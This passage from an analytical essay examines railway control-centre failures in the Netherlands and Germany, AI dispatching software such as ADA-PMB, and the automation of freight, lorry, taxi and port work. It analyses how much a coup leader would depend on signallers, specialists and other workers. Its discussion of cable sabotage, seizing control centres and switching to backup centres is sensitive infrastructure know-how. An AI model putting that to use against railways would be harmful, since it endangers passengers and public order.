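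A failure at Amsterdam's control centre on Sunday 4 June 2023 would have given an army far more trouble. At 5:02 p.m., every workstation there went dead, and the signallers could no longer set routes. ProRail, which manages the Dutch tracks and signals, had to stop all trains around the city, stranding about 4,000 passengers. Trains in the rest of the country kept running.

ProRail and NS's *Evaluatie storing ProRail Verkeersleidingspost Amsterdam 4-5 juni 2023* (2023) traces the failure to a small part in the fibre-optic link between the computers and their database. The link had eight data paths, so that the others could take over if one failed. But the part still worked just well enough that the monitoring software didn't detect the fault, and it damaged some of the messages passing through it. A separate emergency mode depended on the same part and failed too. Staff restarted the workstations,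 which then worked again, and at 8 p.m. ProRail announced that the problem was over. Forty-two minutes later, all the workstations failed again. At 2 a.m., twenty IT specialists were still looking for the cause.

ProRail had a backup control centre in Utrecht, but moving there takes up to four hours, during which no trains can run in the Amsterdam area. Managers kept hoping for a quicker repair, since no earlier failure of this kind had lasted much more than two hours. By 8 p.m. it was too late for a move to save that evening's service. The move began at 3:09 a.m., after signallers had used two unreliable workstations to bring in the last stranded trains, and took just over three hours. The first train, which NS had parked at a platform so that passengers could spend the night in it, left Amsterdam at 7:37 a.m. Normal service resumed at 9 a.m.

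During the night, NS had asked whether drivers could proceed slowly on sight, without the control centre. ProRail refused because it considered this unsafe. That decision seems reasonable when the worst consequence of waiting was many angry passengers, but a military government might well decide differently.

Another Dutch control centre failed on 31 July 2022. Signallers in Rotterdam could no longer see the trains in their area, and ProRail stopped traffic there for safety, according to a ministerial answer to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. ProRail was short of signallers during the April 2022 failure, although the responsible minister saw no connection.

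### Germany's train radio

German drivers and control centres talk over a digital radio network, and trains stop if it fails. On the morning of 8 October 2022, somebody cut two fibre-optic cables that carried the network's traffic, one near Herne in the Ruhr and the other several hundred kilometres away in Berlin. Each cable was the other's backup, according to the encyclopedia entry *October 2022 German railway attack*. Deutsche Bahn, the state-owned railway, reported that trains stopped in Lower Saxony, Bremen, Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein at about 6:30 a.m. and began to run again at about 9:30, after repairs (Ministerium des Innern NRW, *Angriff auf die Kommunikationskabel der Deutschen Bahn in NRW*, 2022). Delays spread as far as Thuringia and lasted there into the evening, but the state's transport ministry counted only nine full cancellations there (Thüringer Ministerium für Infrastruktur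 und Landwirtschaft, *Sabotage an der kritischen Infrastruktur des deutschen Bahnnetzes*, 2022).

Deutsche Bahn blamed sabotage for the 2022 train disruption on the day it happened (DW, *Deutsche Bahn says sabotage behind massive train disruption*, 2022). Press reports in July 2023 suggested that the culprits wanted money, so there may have been no political motive.

A failure of the same radio network stopped every train in Germany late on 23 June 2026. ABC News' *German railway says outage that halted all trains was caused by scheduled* (2026) puts the country's network at about 33,400 km, with some 50,000 trains a day. Workers had replaced a network component as planned, and a software fault followed. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ausfall des Funksystems* reports that a twin system and a further fallback over the public mobile network were both working, but the faulty equipment sent no error message,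 so the automatic switch did not happen. Staff had to rule out a cyberattack and then switch by hand. The radio came back after about two hours. The American flight grounding of 13 November 2026 was also set off by work on a network, in that case a contractor's installation of new equipment.

| Failure | Area stopped | Duration | What got trains moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS planning systems, April 2022 | NS's domestic trains nationwide | Noon until the next morning | Repair and correction of the data |
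| German radio cables, October 2022 | Four northern states | About 3 hours | Repair of the cables |
| Amsterdam control centre, June 2023 | The Amsterdam area | 14.5 hours to the first train, 16 to normal service | Move to the centre in Utrecht |
| German radio network, June 2026 | All of Germany | About 2 hours | Manual switch to the twin system |

In three of the four cases the operator had working backup equipment, but the monitoring software did not detect the fault, so someone had to work out what was wrong and decide to switch. Few specialists can do this, and some work for outside suppliers. In Amsterdam, ProRail first contacted the hardware maker at 3:37 a.m., more than ten hours after the failure. These specialists have a good deal of positional power, though they would rarely think of themselves as railway workers.

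### Holding a centre that works

Anyone can stop a region's trains within minutes by disabling its control centre, without understanding how the centre works. To run trains from a captured centre, a usurper needs signallers, drivers, maintainers and specialists to keep the computers going. The Amsterdam centre had at least eight workstations. With about five people per workstation to cover every shift, it would need some 40 signallers, eight of them at any one time. Soldiers could easily find and threaten 40 people. But on the night of 4 June, no trains could have run even if all the signallers needed had been at their desks and willing to work.

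A sudden failure also leaves trains standing on the line. ProRail took until about 3 a.m. to bring in the last of them, and had to use the failing control system to do so. Until somebody clears them, stranded passenger trains can block a troop train as effectively as the loaded wagons at Luga did in 1917. A usurper willing to let drivers proceed on sight could move a troop train 100 km at 30 km/h in less than three and a half hours if the track were clear, but stationary trains might prevent it from getting out of the suburbs.

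### Who can switch to the backup

A backup centre helps a railway keep running if its main control centre is damaged. It helps much less in a strike, because it duplicates the desks and computers but not the staff. When ProRail moved control from Amsterdam to Utrecht, Amsterdam's signallers moved too. If they had been on strike, nobody in Utrecht would have been qualified to control Amsterdam's lines.

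A second control centre also gives less protection against damage than it seems to, because both centres can fail together if they depend on the same radio network or software. If their failures were independent and each was out of action 1% of the time, both would be out together only 0.01% of the time. Amsterdam's specialists worried about a shared failure, so they started Utrecht from an older copy of the database to avoid carrying the fault over.

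Backup centres may matter more to a government trying to keep control of its railway during a coup. ProRail's specialists shut down Amsterdam's systems, disconnected the centre from the network and connected Utrecht instead, and IT staff can do this work from home. If soldiers occupied the Amsterdam building, specialists loyal to the government could in principle shut down its systems and direct the trains from Utrecht. Specialists loyal to the usurper could do the reverse. The soldiers would therefore need to hold both buildings and find a few technicians who might be anywhere. Even a successful switch between centres stops all trains in the area for several hours, which may be all the government needs.

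Local control needs neither centre. Where stations still have panels and trained staff, as many in Belarus probably did in 2022, a railway can lose its central system and keep moving trains slowly. This helps whoever has the cooperation of the station staff. Lukashenko's railway apparently had enough cooperation to get through the cyberattacks, but a usurper without it would face much the same problem as Kornilov. Removing the local panels and staff removes that obstacle for a usurper, but it also leaves nobody at the stations who can keep trains moving when the centre fails.

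## Computer and AI dispatching on railways

On many busy lines, software now sets most of the routes, but a person still usually decides which train waits when several are late. The German railway has tested a program around Frankfurt that recommends such decisions. Staff were free to ignore its advice and followed about 70% of it. Researchers have also let programs make the decisions themselves, but only in simulation.

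### What a dispatcher decides

The timetable determines which train goes where until trains run late and the dispatcher has to revise it. The dispatcher can change the order in which trains pass a junction, send a train to another track or platform, or hold one so that passengers can change into it or so that it doesn't block a full station. The dispatcher can also cancel a train, or turn it round before the end of its route so that at least its return journey starts on time.

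Suppose a single-track section takes 6 minutes to cross. An express due to enter at 10:00 arrives at 10:05, and a local train is due to enter from the other end at 10:07. If the express goes first, it clears the section at 10:11 and the local starts 4 minutes late. If the local goes first, it clears the section at 10:13 and the express loses another 8 minutes.

Suppose a dispatcher must hold either a local train for 4 minutes or an express for 8. If both trains count equally, the express should go first. But if the local carries 300 passengers and the express 100, holding the local delays its passengers by a total of 1,200 minutes, while holding the express delays its passengers by only 800. *Review on Electric Railway System Optimization* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists total delay, the number of late trains and the cost to passengers among the usual goals of scheduling programs. Which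 train should go first in this example depends on which goal the railway picks, and even on how long a delay must be before the railway counts a train as late.

| What the railway counts | Express first | Local first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of added delay | 4 | 8 | Express first |
| Passenger-minutes of added delay | 1,200 | 800 | Local first |
| Trains at least 6 minutes late | 0 | 1 | Express first |
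| Trains at least 3 minutes late | 2 | 1 | Local first |

Somebody therefore has to make a policy decision about the goal, and the weight of each train's delay, before a computer can find the best plan. Deutsche Bahn's *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024) describes the company's two dispatching programs, which have different goals. ADA-PMB is meant to improve punctuality across the whole network, and KI Dispo is meant to improve it for passengers. The two could well give opposite advice about the express and the local. If the express were full of soldiers, whoever set the weights could give it priority at every junction by changing one number.

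### Why the choices multiply

A conflict between two trains has two solutions, since either can go first. Ten separate conflicts have 1,024 combinations of solutions, and thirty have more than a billion. The conflicts usually affect each other, because a local train that waits 4 minutes may then block a freight train further on.

The choice of route adds far more combinations. A train that passes four stations, with three usable tracks at each, has 81 possible routes. *Self-organizing railway traffic management* (Naldini, Oddi and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 km of line east of Milan where each train had between 2 and 64,512 possible routes, with a median of 256. Ten trains with 256 routes each have about 10²⁴ possible combinations of routes, not counting the different orders in which the trains could run.

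Dispatchers deal with this by ignoring nearly all the possibilities. They rely on experience and a few simple rules, and often solve one conflict at a time. Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* that most dispatching still relies on human expertise, and they attribute this to the explosion in the number of choices. Two of them work for Swiss Federal Railways (SBB), so they presumably know how dispatching is done on at least one busy railway.

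### From automatic route setting to optimisation

Automatic route setting avoids most of the problem by following an existing plan. On a modern panel, an operator only has to select the signals where a route starts and ends (Railway News, *The Digital Navigator*, 2025). Automatic route setting selects them for the operator. If trains arrive in the wrong order, a simple version keeps the timetabled order, lets the first arrival go first, or leaves the decision to the signaller.

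ADA-PMB uses mathematical optimisation to look for a better dispatching plan. It belongs to DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn subsidiary that runs most of Germany's tracks. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes how the program calculates its advice. The program copies the current situation from the control centre, including closures, train positions and the routes already set, and works out which paths and speeds are possible for each train. It then writes the rules of the railway as equations and inequalities, for example that two trains cannot occupy the same section at once. A commercial solver spends up to 60 seconds looking for the plan with the least delay at passenger stops, taking account of each train's priority.

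The solver can rule out many plans without checking each one. If it has found a complete plan that causes 80 minutes of delay, and can prove that every plan in which the local goes first causes at least 90, it can discard all of those. The same kind of proof shows how close the best plan so far is to the best possible. If that plan causes 100 minutes of delay and no plan can cause less than 90, it is within 10% of the best possible. ADA-PMB gives advice only when its plan is at least that close.

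Machine learning has a small part in this. The program reuses pieces of its previous plan as hints about where to search. For trains without a usable earlier plan, a model trained on past traffic predicts the speeds, and the solver can disregard a bad prediction. Zieger and Richta decided against relying on machine learning alone because it is hard to explain why such a program produced a plan or to prove that the plan is the best one. DB InfraGO must by law treat competing train companies equally, so it needs to be able to justify putting one company's train ahead of another's.

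Liu and colleagues rate several optimisation methods as too slow for real-time use. DB InfraGO produces plans in time by dividing the network into small areas and often looking only 20 minutes ahead. The results for each area are used in the next calculation for neighbouring areas. The combined plan may not be the best for the whole network.

### Self-organizing traffic on an Italian line

Naldini and colleagues divided the problem further, giving each train its own program. They call this self-organizing traffic, although the drivers take no part in it. One advantage is that competing train companies would not have to tell the track owner, or each other, what a delay costs them.

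Every five minutes, each train's program identifies the trains that could get in its way within the next 15 minutes, about ten on average. It calculates a plan for its own train and these neighbours, using its own weights for their delays, and keeps the existing plan as an alternative. The programs exchange plans and check which ones are compatible. If a program's plan clashes with its neighbours' plans, it switches to one that fits better. If several fit equally well, it picks the best one for its own train. Once the neighbours' plans agree, the control centre merges them.

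The control centre still has to repair the combined plan when trains that were not neighbours have plans that clash later, which happened in only 3.5% of cases. It keeps what the programs have agreed for the near future and changes later timings to reduce total delay, without knowing the companies' weights.

The researchers tested this in a detailed simulation of the line between Segrate and Ospitaletto, which carries freight, regional, intercity and high-speed trains. They ran 35 scenarios with 93 trains each and drew the initial delays from historical data. They compared the results with those from a first come, first served rule and from a central program that optimised all the trains together.

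| Compared with | Average reduction in total delay | The same, with weighted delays |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 28% | 31% |
| Central program, 3 minutes per decision | 4% | 5% |
| Central program, 3 minutes, with fewer routes to consider | 2% | 3% |

Self-organization also came very close to a central program that had an hour for each decision, and did better in 11 of the 35 scenarios. This version of the program had slightly but significantly less total delay, but weighted delay did not differ significantly.

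Most of the benefit seems to come from dividing the problem into smaller ones. Given three minutes, the central program was on average almost 20% away from a provably best plan, while the trains' programs solved nearly all of their smaller problems completely. In 82% of the rounds, the trains' first choices were compatible, so they had nothing to negotiate. A central computer could probably get much of this benefit by dividing up the traffic itself.

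The real line may also have little to gain. The researchers found no significant room for improvement in the original timetable, so they compressed a full day's timetable into seven hours. Their result is therefore about a much busier railway than the real one.

They also had to choose weights without knowing how many people or how much freight each train carried. With advice from industry, they drew weights between 21 and 36 for regional trains and between 24 and 40 for high-speed trains. In the single-track example, the local goes first only if its weight is more than double that of the express. With these weights, a high-speed train would always go first, even if it were nearly empty and the local were full.

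### Reinforcement learning with 80 trains

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in a simulator and learns which choices lead to good results. Training is slow, but the trained program can decide quickly, without searching through millions of plans. Castagna and colleagues tested this approach in Flatland, an open-source simulator that represents the railway as a grid of cells. Its trains break down at random and can deadlock, meaning they block one another permanently.

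Earlier programs used one set of learned rules for everything a train did. Each train departs only once but needs many decisions along the way, so these programs had few examples from which to learn when to let it start. In the researchers' own tests, fewer than 15% of forward moves were departures. They therefore trained two separate programs. One decides whether a train should start or wait, and the other decides at each junction whether a moving train should keep to its path, take another or stop.

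Both programs learned mainly by imitating a slower program that searched through possible futures in the simulator. The researchers kept only the examples in which a train reached its destination. They trained the routing program first, until more than half of 15 trains arrived in a test, and then trained the departure program to work with it.

The evaluation had five levels, from 7 trains to 80, with 50 random runs for each method at each level. There were four other methods for comparison:

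- a greedy method, which always takes the shortest way
- prioritised planning, from the winning entry in a 2020 Flatland competition, which plans trains one after another around those already planned
- a deadlock-avoidance method, which keeps trains on fixed paths
- TreeLSTM, an earlier learning program that uses one set of rules for all decisions

With 7 or 10 trains, all the methods except the greedy one did about equally well, and prioritised planning got the most trains to their destinations. As traffic grew, the new method outperformed the others. With 80 trains, it got about half to their destinations, and no more than four on average ended in deadlock. Castagna and colleagues say that their method nearly doubled the number of arrivals.

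The departure program accounts for much of the system's success in heavy traffic. When the researchers replaced it with a greedy one, the routing program still matched the full system with up to 10 trains, but with more trains it ended in deadlock about as often as the fully greedy method. One of a dispatcher's main jobs is to hold trains back before they can block the line, and the departure program apparently learned to do this, though it was too cautious in light traffic.

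But this does not show that the program could run a railway. If half of 80 trains arrive and at most four are stuck, most of the others probably never set out. The test was unusually crowded, with about 64 trains active at the peak, because all of them ran at the same speed. The older methods were designed for trains of different speeds and did worse here than in their original tests, so the comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. The researchers also assumed perfect communication and no shortage of staff or rolling stock. They did not compare their program with human dispatchers.

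### Language-model agents

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, could help dispatchers with the telephone calls and messages that take up much of their time. If a maintainer reports that a set of points will stay locked until noon, a language-model agent could enter the restriction in an optimisation program, run it, and explain the new plan to the train companies. Current models can probably do this, but none of the systems described here uses a language model to decide the order of trains.

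In *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb*, Richta (2025) includes generative AI among the methods available to railways but warns that no method suits every task. Richta leads the team behind ADA-PMB, and the team's objection to unexplained decisions would apply to a language model that chose the order of trains by itself. An agent that left this choice to an optimisation program could still show how close the plan was to the best one. An optimisation program will minimise any total its operators specify, whereas a language model might refuse an instruction it considered unlawful.

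### German dispatchers and their software

In March 2026, individual staff still made all dispatching decisions on German railways and AI was used only in pilots, according to Taskforce zuverlässige Bahn (2026), a group of officials, railway companies and unions that the transport ministry had convened. Pilots of ADA-PMB, an AI scheduling assistant, began in 2020 on Berlin's suburban railway, where all trains run at similar speeds, and reached the mixed traffic between Frankfurt and Hanau in 2022. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* lists four regions that now use it, which are the Frankfurt area, the lines from Munich to Lindau and from Stuttgart to Plochingen, and lines in North Rhine-Westphalia. The task force called for a wider introduction from early 2027.

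In the version that Zieger and Richta described in 2025, the advice appears in a separate window. The dispatcher reads it, finds the trains on the main screen and, if the advice seems sensible, phones the signaller who sets the route. When there are many conflicts, staff may have no time for this, so they may not use the advice when they need it most. In the planned version, the dispatcher accepts a recommendation on the main screen and the computer forwards it to the signaller, who can still reject it, so the two need to talk only if they disagree.

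Richta (2025) reported that staff followed a program's advice about the order in which trains should join a line around Frankfurt 7,183 times and did not follow it 3,048 times. Where trains ran as the program suggested, they gained an estimated 100 seconds on average. The task force refers more cautiously to gains of up to 100 seconds. The effect varied a lot between places and was weak at Frankfurt's main station. Staff chose which advice to follow and may have picked the cases where it was most likely to work, so the average gain might be smaller if they followed all of it.

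Dispatchers of Deutsche Bahn's suburban trains use KI Dispo, which likewise makes recommendations. They can run a simulation to see the effect before they decide. Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB* reports that the system can make up delays of up to eight minutes in Stuttgart, and that the company is also introducing it in Munich and the Rhine-Main region around Frankfurt.

DB InfraGO's predecessor tested an earlier dispatching assistant for a year in 2011 and 2012 and found it useful, but never adopted it for dispatching. According to the trade magazine Deine Bahn, the assistant's algorithms have instead supplied drivers with speed advice since 2018.

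The software has not obviously reduced the number of dispatchers. The Taskforce zuverlässige Bahn wants DB InfraGO to hire more of them for long-distance freight routes and diversions that nobody actively manages now. It expects better software to limit how many the company will need later. On parts of the line from Munich to Lindau, where no dispatcher supervises the trains, signallers have received the software's advice directly since 2025. The program does some of a dispatcher's work there, but it has not replaced anybody.

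The German task force expects clearer staff savings from moving signallers into digital control centres, and it wants up to four open by the end of 2027. It says the move will greatly reduce the number of retiring signallers that DB InfraGO has to replace. It also expects the centres to cope better with short-notice absences, because signallers could switch between areas more easily. That would presumably help during a strike too, if enough signallers knew the areas concerned. As in Britain and America, concentrating the work in fewer places seems to reduce staffing more than better advice about which train should wait.

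### Switzerland, Britain and beyond

Other railways are also more willing to let software carry out a plan than change one. The table shows general practice, which varies between lines.

| Railway | What software does by itself | What it recommends | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Sets routine routes on modern equipment | Order and routes of late trains, on some lines | Dispatcher and signaller |
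| Switzerland | Sets routine routes | Solutions to conflicts, speeds for drivers | Dispatcher, signaller or driver |
| Britain | Sets routes and makes simple choices of order on many main lines | Changes to the plan, at some centres | Signaller |
| US freight | Sets routes on some lines with centralized traffic control (CTC) | Where trains should meet | Dispatcher |
| China, high-speed lines | Sets routes from the dispatcher's plan | Changes to the plan, on some newer lines | Dispatcher |
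| India, most lines | Very little | Very little | Controllers and station masters decide |

SBB developed its own Rail Control System to monitor and dispatch about 10,000 trains a day, according to Global Railway Review's *SBB Webinar* (2017). The system detects conflicts. One module calculates how to manage trains at bottlenecks such as the western approach to Zurich, and another advises drivers on speed so that they can avoid stopping. It is unclear how often the bottleneck module acts without a dispatcher's approval, or whether SBB needs fewer dispatchers as a result.

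Switzerland also depends heavily on one supplier. Railway PRO's *SBB is preparing a new generation of digital train control systems* reports that only Siemens has the expertise to keep SBB's train control system, Iltis, running. SBB expects to need Iltis until the early 2040s and has set aside up to 280 million francs for technical support until 2045 at the latest. This gives Siemens engineers positional power over SBB, although they don't work for it.

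Britain has used automatic route setting since the 1980s. A signaller can switch it off for one train or a whole area. The system lets each signaller handle more traffic, but Britain still had about 5,000 signallers in 2022. The large American freight railways have also used planning software for years, and their number of dispatchers per mile of track has not fallen much.

India is at the other extreme. On most lines, a controller follows the trains on a computerised chart and telephones the station masters, who set the routes at their own stations. To move a train across the country, a usurper would still need people at many stations along the way to cooperate, much as Kornilov did. On a Chinese high-speed line, far fewer people would have to cooperate. It is unclear how much dispatching software has changed staff numbers in either country.

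Europe's railways are developing software that would resolve conflicts between trains by itself, under a dispatcher's supervision. Europe's Rail rates its own version at level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, which means it has worked in realistic tests but is not ready for daily service. A Swedish program that updates the traffic plan in real time predicts running times to within 30 seconds, according to Europe's Rail. The Swedish infrastructure manager planned to connect the program to its operational systems for testing in spring 2026.

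### What still needs a person

In an emergency, the dispatcher or signaller has to find out what happened before any program can plan around it. A driver who reports hitting something may have hit a branch or a person. Somebody has to stop other trains, call an ambulance, perhaps have the power switched off, and judge when it is safe to start again. Software can speed up parts of this, but it depends on reports from people who may be frightened or mistaken, as the track gang was in the Australian runaway of 2018.

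Signal failures also need a person's judgement. A German driver cannot pass a failed signal without a formal order from the signaller, who usually dictates it by telephone. The task force wants all railways to be able to send these orders to a driver's tablet by December 2026. Sending them this way roughly halved the wait in tests, but a signaller still has to decide that the train can proceed.

Work on the track causes a similar problem. ADA-PMB accounts for a closed track only if the closure is in its data, and people enter much of a railway's data by hand. If a maintenance team finishes early, the program may needlessly send trains the long way round. If somebody forgets to record a closure, it may recommend a track that no train can use. The signaller has to check that a route is safe before setting it, and may know about work that the program has missed.

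Some faults lie outside the model. ADA-PMB does not consider whether two journeys need the same train or crew, partly because it lacks the data. It could therefore recommend a plan that fails because a driver has not arrived. A better program for choosing the order of trains at junctions would have done little to help NS in April 2022, when it lost track of its trains and crews.

A program can take over the calculation more easily than the legal responsibility. In Germany, staff still make the final decision and carry out the safety check, and the Federal Network Agency checks that ADA-PMB treats train companies equally. If a program made the decisions alone, DB InfraGO would still be responsible for them. A dispatcher who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may not examine each one closely, but the approval shows who was responsible.

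Safety equipment is less of an obstacle, because with the interlocking in place, a bad plan normally causes delays rather than a collision. A railway could connect an optimisation program to its route-setting equipment and let the program carry out its own recommendations during normal operation. Staff around Frankfurt did not follow the advice on 3,048 occasions, and some of those decisions drew on local knowledge. The railway would lose that knowledge, but it could probably keep many trains moving.

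The railway would then depend more on the software. Richta recommends considering whether to keep a non-AI fallback and staff trained to operate it, and notes that this matters more now because railways carry military traffic. Such staff would need regular practice, because a dispatcher who has spent years approving a computer's plans may be much slower at making one when the computer fails.

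## Which transport jobs machines may take next, and what a usurper would gain

Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week in American cities. Most American freight trains still carry two crew members, although trains don't need steering. Law, union contracts and the cost of replacing old equipment evidently affect the order in which machines take over jobs at least as much as the difficulty of the work does.

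A usurper could scrap a safety rule or a contract in a morning, but a train without the equipment to drive itself would still need a driver, and fitting that equipment takes years. A coup is decided in days, so a usurper would benefit only from automation that employers had already installed for their own reasons.

### Main-line trains

The large American freight railways employ roughly 50,000 people in train crews. A typical crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (11th Cir. 2026). The engineer does nearly everything needed to move the train. The conductor looks after the wagons, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns.

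Some railways would like to run trains with the engineer alone, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the safety regulator, has changed its position on this more than once. In 2013 a runaway oil train with a one-person crew killed 47 people at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The FRA proposed a minimum crew of two in 2016, then dropped the idea in 2019 because its accident data did not show that one person was less safe. A court threw out that decision in 2021, and the FRA adopted a two-person rule in April 2024. Small railways can still use one person on many trains if they notify the FRA and follow certain safety rules. A large railway must first convince the FRA, through a risk assessment, that one person would be at least as safe as two.

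Six railways and two trade associations challenged the rule, and on 11 August 2026 the court upheld it by two votes to one. The dissenting judge thought the FRA had not adequately explained its change of position or considered the cost, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*. The Trump administration defended the rule in court, and the engineers' union, BLET, congratulated it on winning. The railways said they were considering their options. More than 98.5% of about 13,500 public comments had supported the rule, but unions can organise comment campaigns, and the accident data is still limited. A later regulator could well reverse the policy again.

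Scrapping the rule would not produce driverless freight trains. Apart from some remote-control work, its exceptions allow a crew of one rather than no crew. Main lines also have level crossings, trespassers and fallen trees, and somebody has to walk back along a train up to three miles long when a coupling breaks. Rio Tinto took six years to automate a railway it owned outright. The next American steps are much smaller. Columbia, Missouri, will use a $16 million federal grant to put self-propelled battery wagons on its municipal railway, according to Progressive Railroading's *Intramotev to develop first federally regulated case for autonomous rail cars*. The manufacturer's earlier wagons ran in places such as loops of track at mines.

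Under a rule requiring crews of two, 40 troop trains need 80 people. A usurper would presumably ignore the rule and send the engineers alone, so the rule would not stop the trains. But it keeps more trained people on the railway and puts a colleague in the cab who might object.

### Lorries

About two million Americans drive heavy lorries. Aurora, a leading developer of driverless lorries, began commercial runs in Texas in May 2025, but within weeks the manufacturer Paccar asked it to put observers back in the cabs. Aurora then bought lorries of another make. It had 25 lorries in total operating in July 2026 and expected about 200 by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). If 200 lorries ran without drivers and each did the work of three people, they would replace 600 drivers, or 0.03% of the country's lorry drivers.

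That share could grow quickly. Roush, which fits Aurora's equipment, aimed to be equipping lorries at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026)). Aurora's rival Kodiak planned to start driverless long-haul service by the end of 2026, and in September it said its safety case was 93% complete (Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026)). Volvo and its partners had launched a service in Texas by early October (FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026)) and intend to remove the drivers in early 2027. Much depends on whether investors keep funding these companies, since Aurora lost $270 million in one quarter on revenue of $2 million.

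Motorway driving between large depots is the easiest part of a lorry driver's work to automate. City deliveries, bad weather and roadside breakdowns are harder. The law also varies by state. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that California issued its first permits to test driverless lorries in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

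Lorry drivers have less positional power than signallers because other traffic can usually get round a parked lorry. Together they can still do a lot of damage, but they don't always use that power to defend a lawful government. In October 1972 a strike by Chilean lorry owners pushed President Salvador Allende to bring military officers into his cabinet. Another strike was under way when the army overthrew Allende in September 1973, and driverless lorries might have helped him.

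An army has its own lorries and soldiers to drive them, so a usurper would hardly need Aurora's driverless lorries on the first day. They would be more useful in the following weeks if the country's drivers went on strike. A few thousand could keep the capital's food shops partly stocked, provided that people still loaded, fuelled and repaired them.

### City driving and Waymo's pause

More than a million Americans probably drive taxis or work for ride-hailing apps, many of them part-time. Waymo is already replacing some of this work, and its safety record helps it expand. An independent study found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

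In November 2026 one company's decision stopped a whole category of these rides. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways. The order applied only in California, but Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo had done the same after similar incidents in May, and the rides had started to return only in late July.

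Human drivers could have stopped the same rides only if thousands of them in several states had refused to use freeways. At Waymo, a handful of managers could decide to stop them, and engineers could do it by changing a setting. A usurper would need those managers and engineers to keep the cars running, but could also stop the cars, perhaps to keep crowds away from a square, by persuading or frightening only those few people.

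Waymo's remote staff could also stop its cars. The company told Congress in early 2026 that about 70 of them were on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, and that some worked in the Philippines. They don't steer, but they respond when a car requests help with an unclear situation. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and so many Waymos requested help at once that responses were delayed and many cars sat in the road. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that there are "a lot of human components behind the scenes". People outside the company can also cause trouble, as when a San Francisco prankster got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street.

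Taxis matter little to a coup, whether people or machines drive them. Buses matter more because they take staff to work at power stations and control centres, but a driverless bus service would still need somebody to deal with passengers.

### Ports and the dockworkers' contract

About 70,000 dockworkers handle cargo at American ports on the Atlantic, Gulf and Pacific coasts. Machines have been able to do part of their job since at least 1993, when Rotterdam opened a terminal where driverless vehicles carried containers between the quay and the stacks, and automatic cranes sorted them. But *Container Port Automation* (International Transport Forum, 2021) put automated terminals at only about 4% of the world's container capacity and found that they were generally no more productive than others. Automated terminals are expensive to build, and an operator usually has to close part of a working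 terminal to convert it.

The dockworkers' union on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), has also bargained over automation. About 47,000 of its members struck for three days in October 2024. They went back after employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, and the two sides settled the automation terms the following January. The contract keeps an existing ban on fully automated equipment, which it defines as machinery "devoid of human interaction". Employers can add semi-automated cranes but must agree on staffing with the union, reportedly including a new job for each crane. The contract runs until September 2030.

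The ILA was bargaining over its future leverage as well as its members' jobs, because a strike can stop a crane that needs a person. In 1960 the union on the Pacific coast instead let employers introduce machinery in return for about $29 million for pensions and guaranteed pay. Its members did fairly well out of this, but a union that has sold its leverage can't sell it again. The ILA will have to bargain for its protection again in 2030, and by then employers may have better machines and more reason to sit out a strike.

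Automation leaves some dockworkers in a stronger position. Lashers climb onto the ship to fasten and release the rods that secure the containers, and the cranes cannot unload until the lashers have finished. In October 2025 lashers at two companies in Rotterdam went on strike, and for several days they stopped most container ships from loading or unloading, even at the port's most automated terminals.

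For a usurper, ports matter for supplies over weeks rather than on the first night. In 2024 the ILA promised that its members would keep handling military cargo during their strike. That made sense in a pay dispute, but in a coup the same members might refuse military cargo and handle everything else. A fully automated terminal could not selectively refuse cargo in this way unless somebody had programmed it to.

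### Maintenance and recovery

Roughly 45,000 people maintain the track, signals, locomotives and wagons of the large American railways. Machines increasingly do the inspections. Progressive Railroading's *Hands-free machinery* (2026) shows a device under a locomotive that measures the track automatically as the train moves. Repairs are much harder to automate, because a maintainer may have to dig out a flooded cable one night and free a frozen set of points the next, often in places vehicles can barely reach.

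Maintainers' strikes usually take effect slowly, because equipment that works today will mostly work tomorrow. About 300 signal workers at CPKC, a railway that runs from Canada to Mexico, struck for nearly three months in 2026, according to *Rail & Labor News from RWU* (2026), the newsletter of the activist group Railroad Workers United. Nearly nine in ten of them voted against the company's terms, but they went back to work while others decided their terms. A railway that can hold out for three months has presumably found managers or contractors to do the urgent repairs. Maintainers would have more leverage than this during a coup if someone were also breaking the equipment, since Belarus kept its trains running in 2022 only because staff repaired the burnt signalling.

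Qualifications affect how quickly an employer can find substitutes. Progressive Railroading's *Legislators ask FRA not to rescind dispatch, signaling certification requirements* reports that legislators have asked the FRA to keep its certification requirements for dispatchers and signal workers. Dropping certification would save railways money and let them put substitutes to work sooner.

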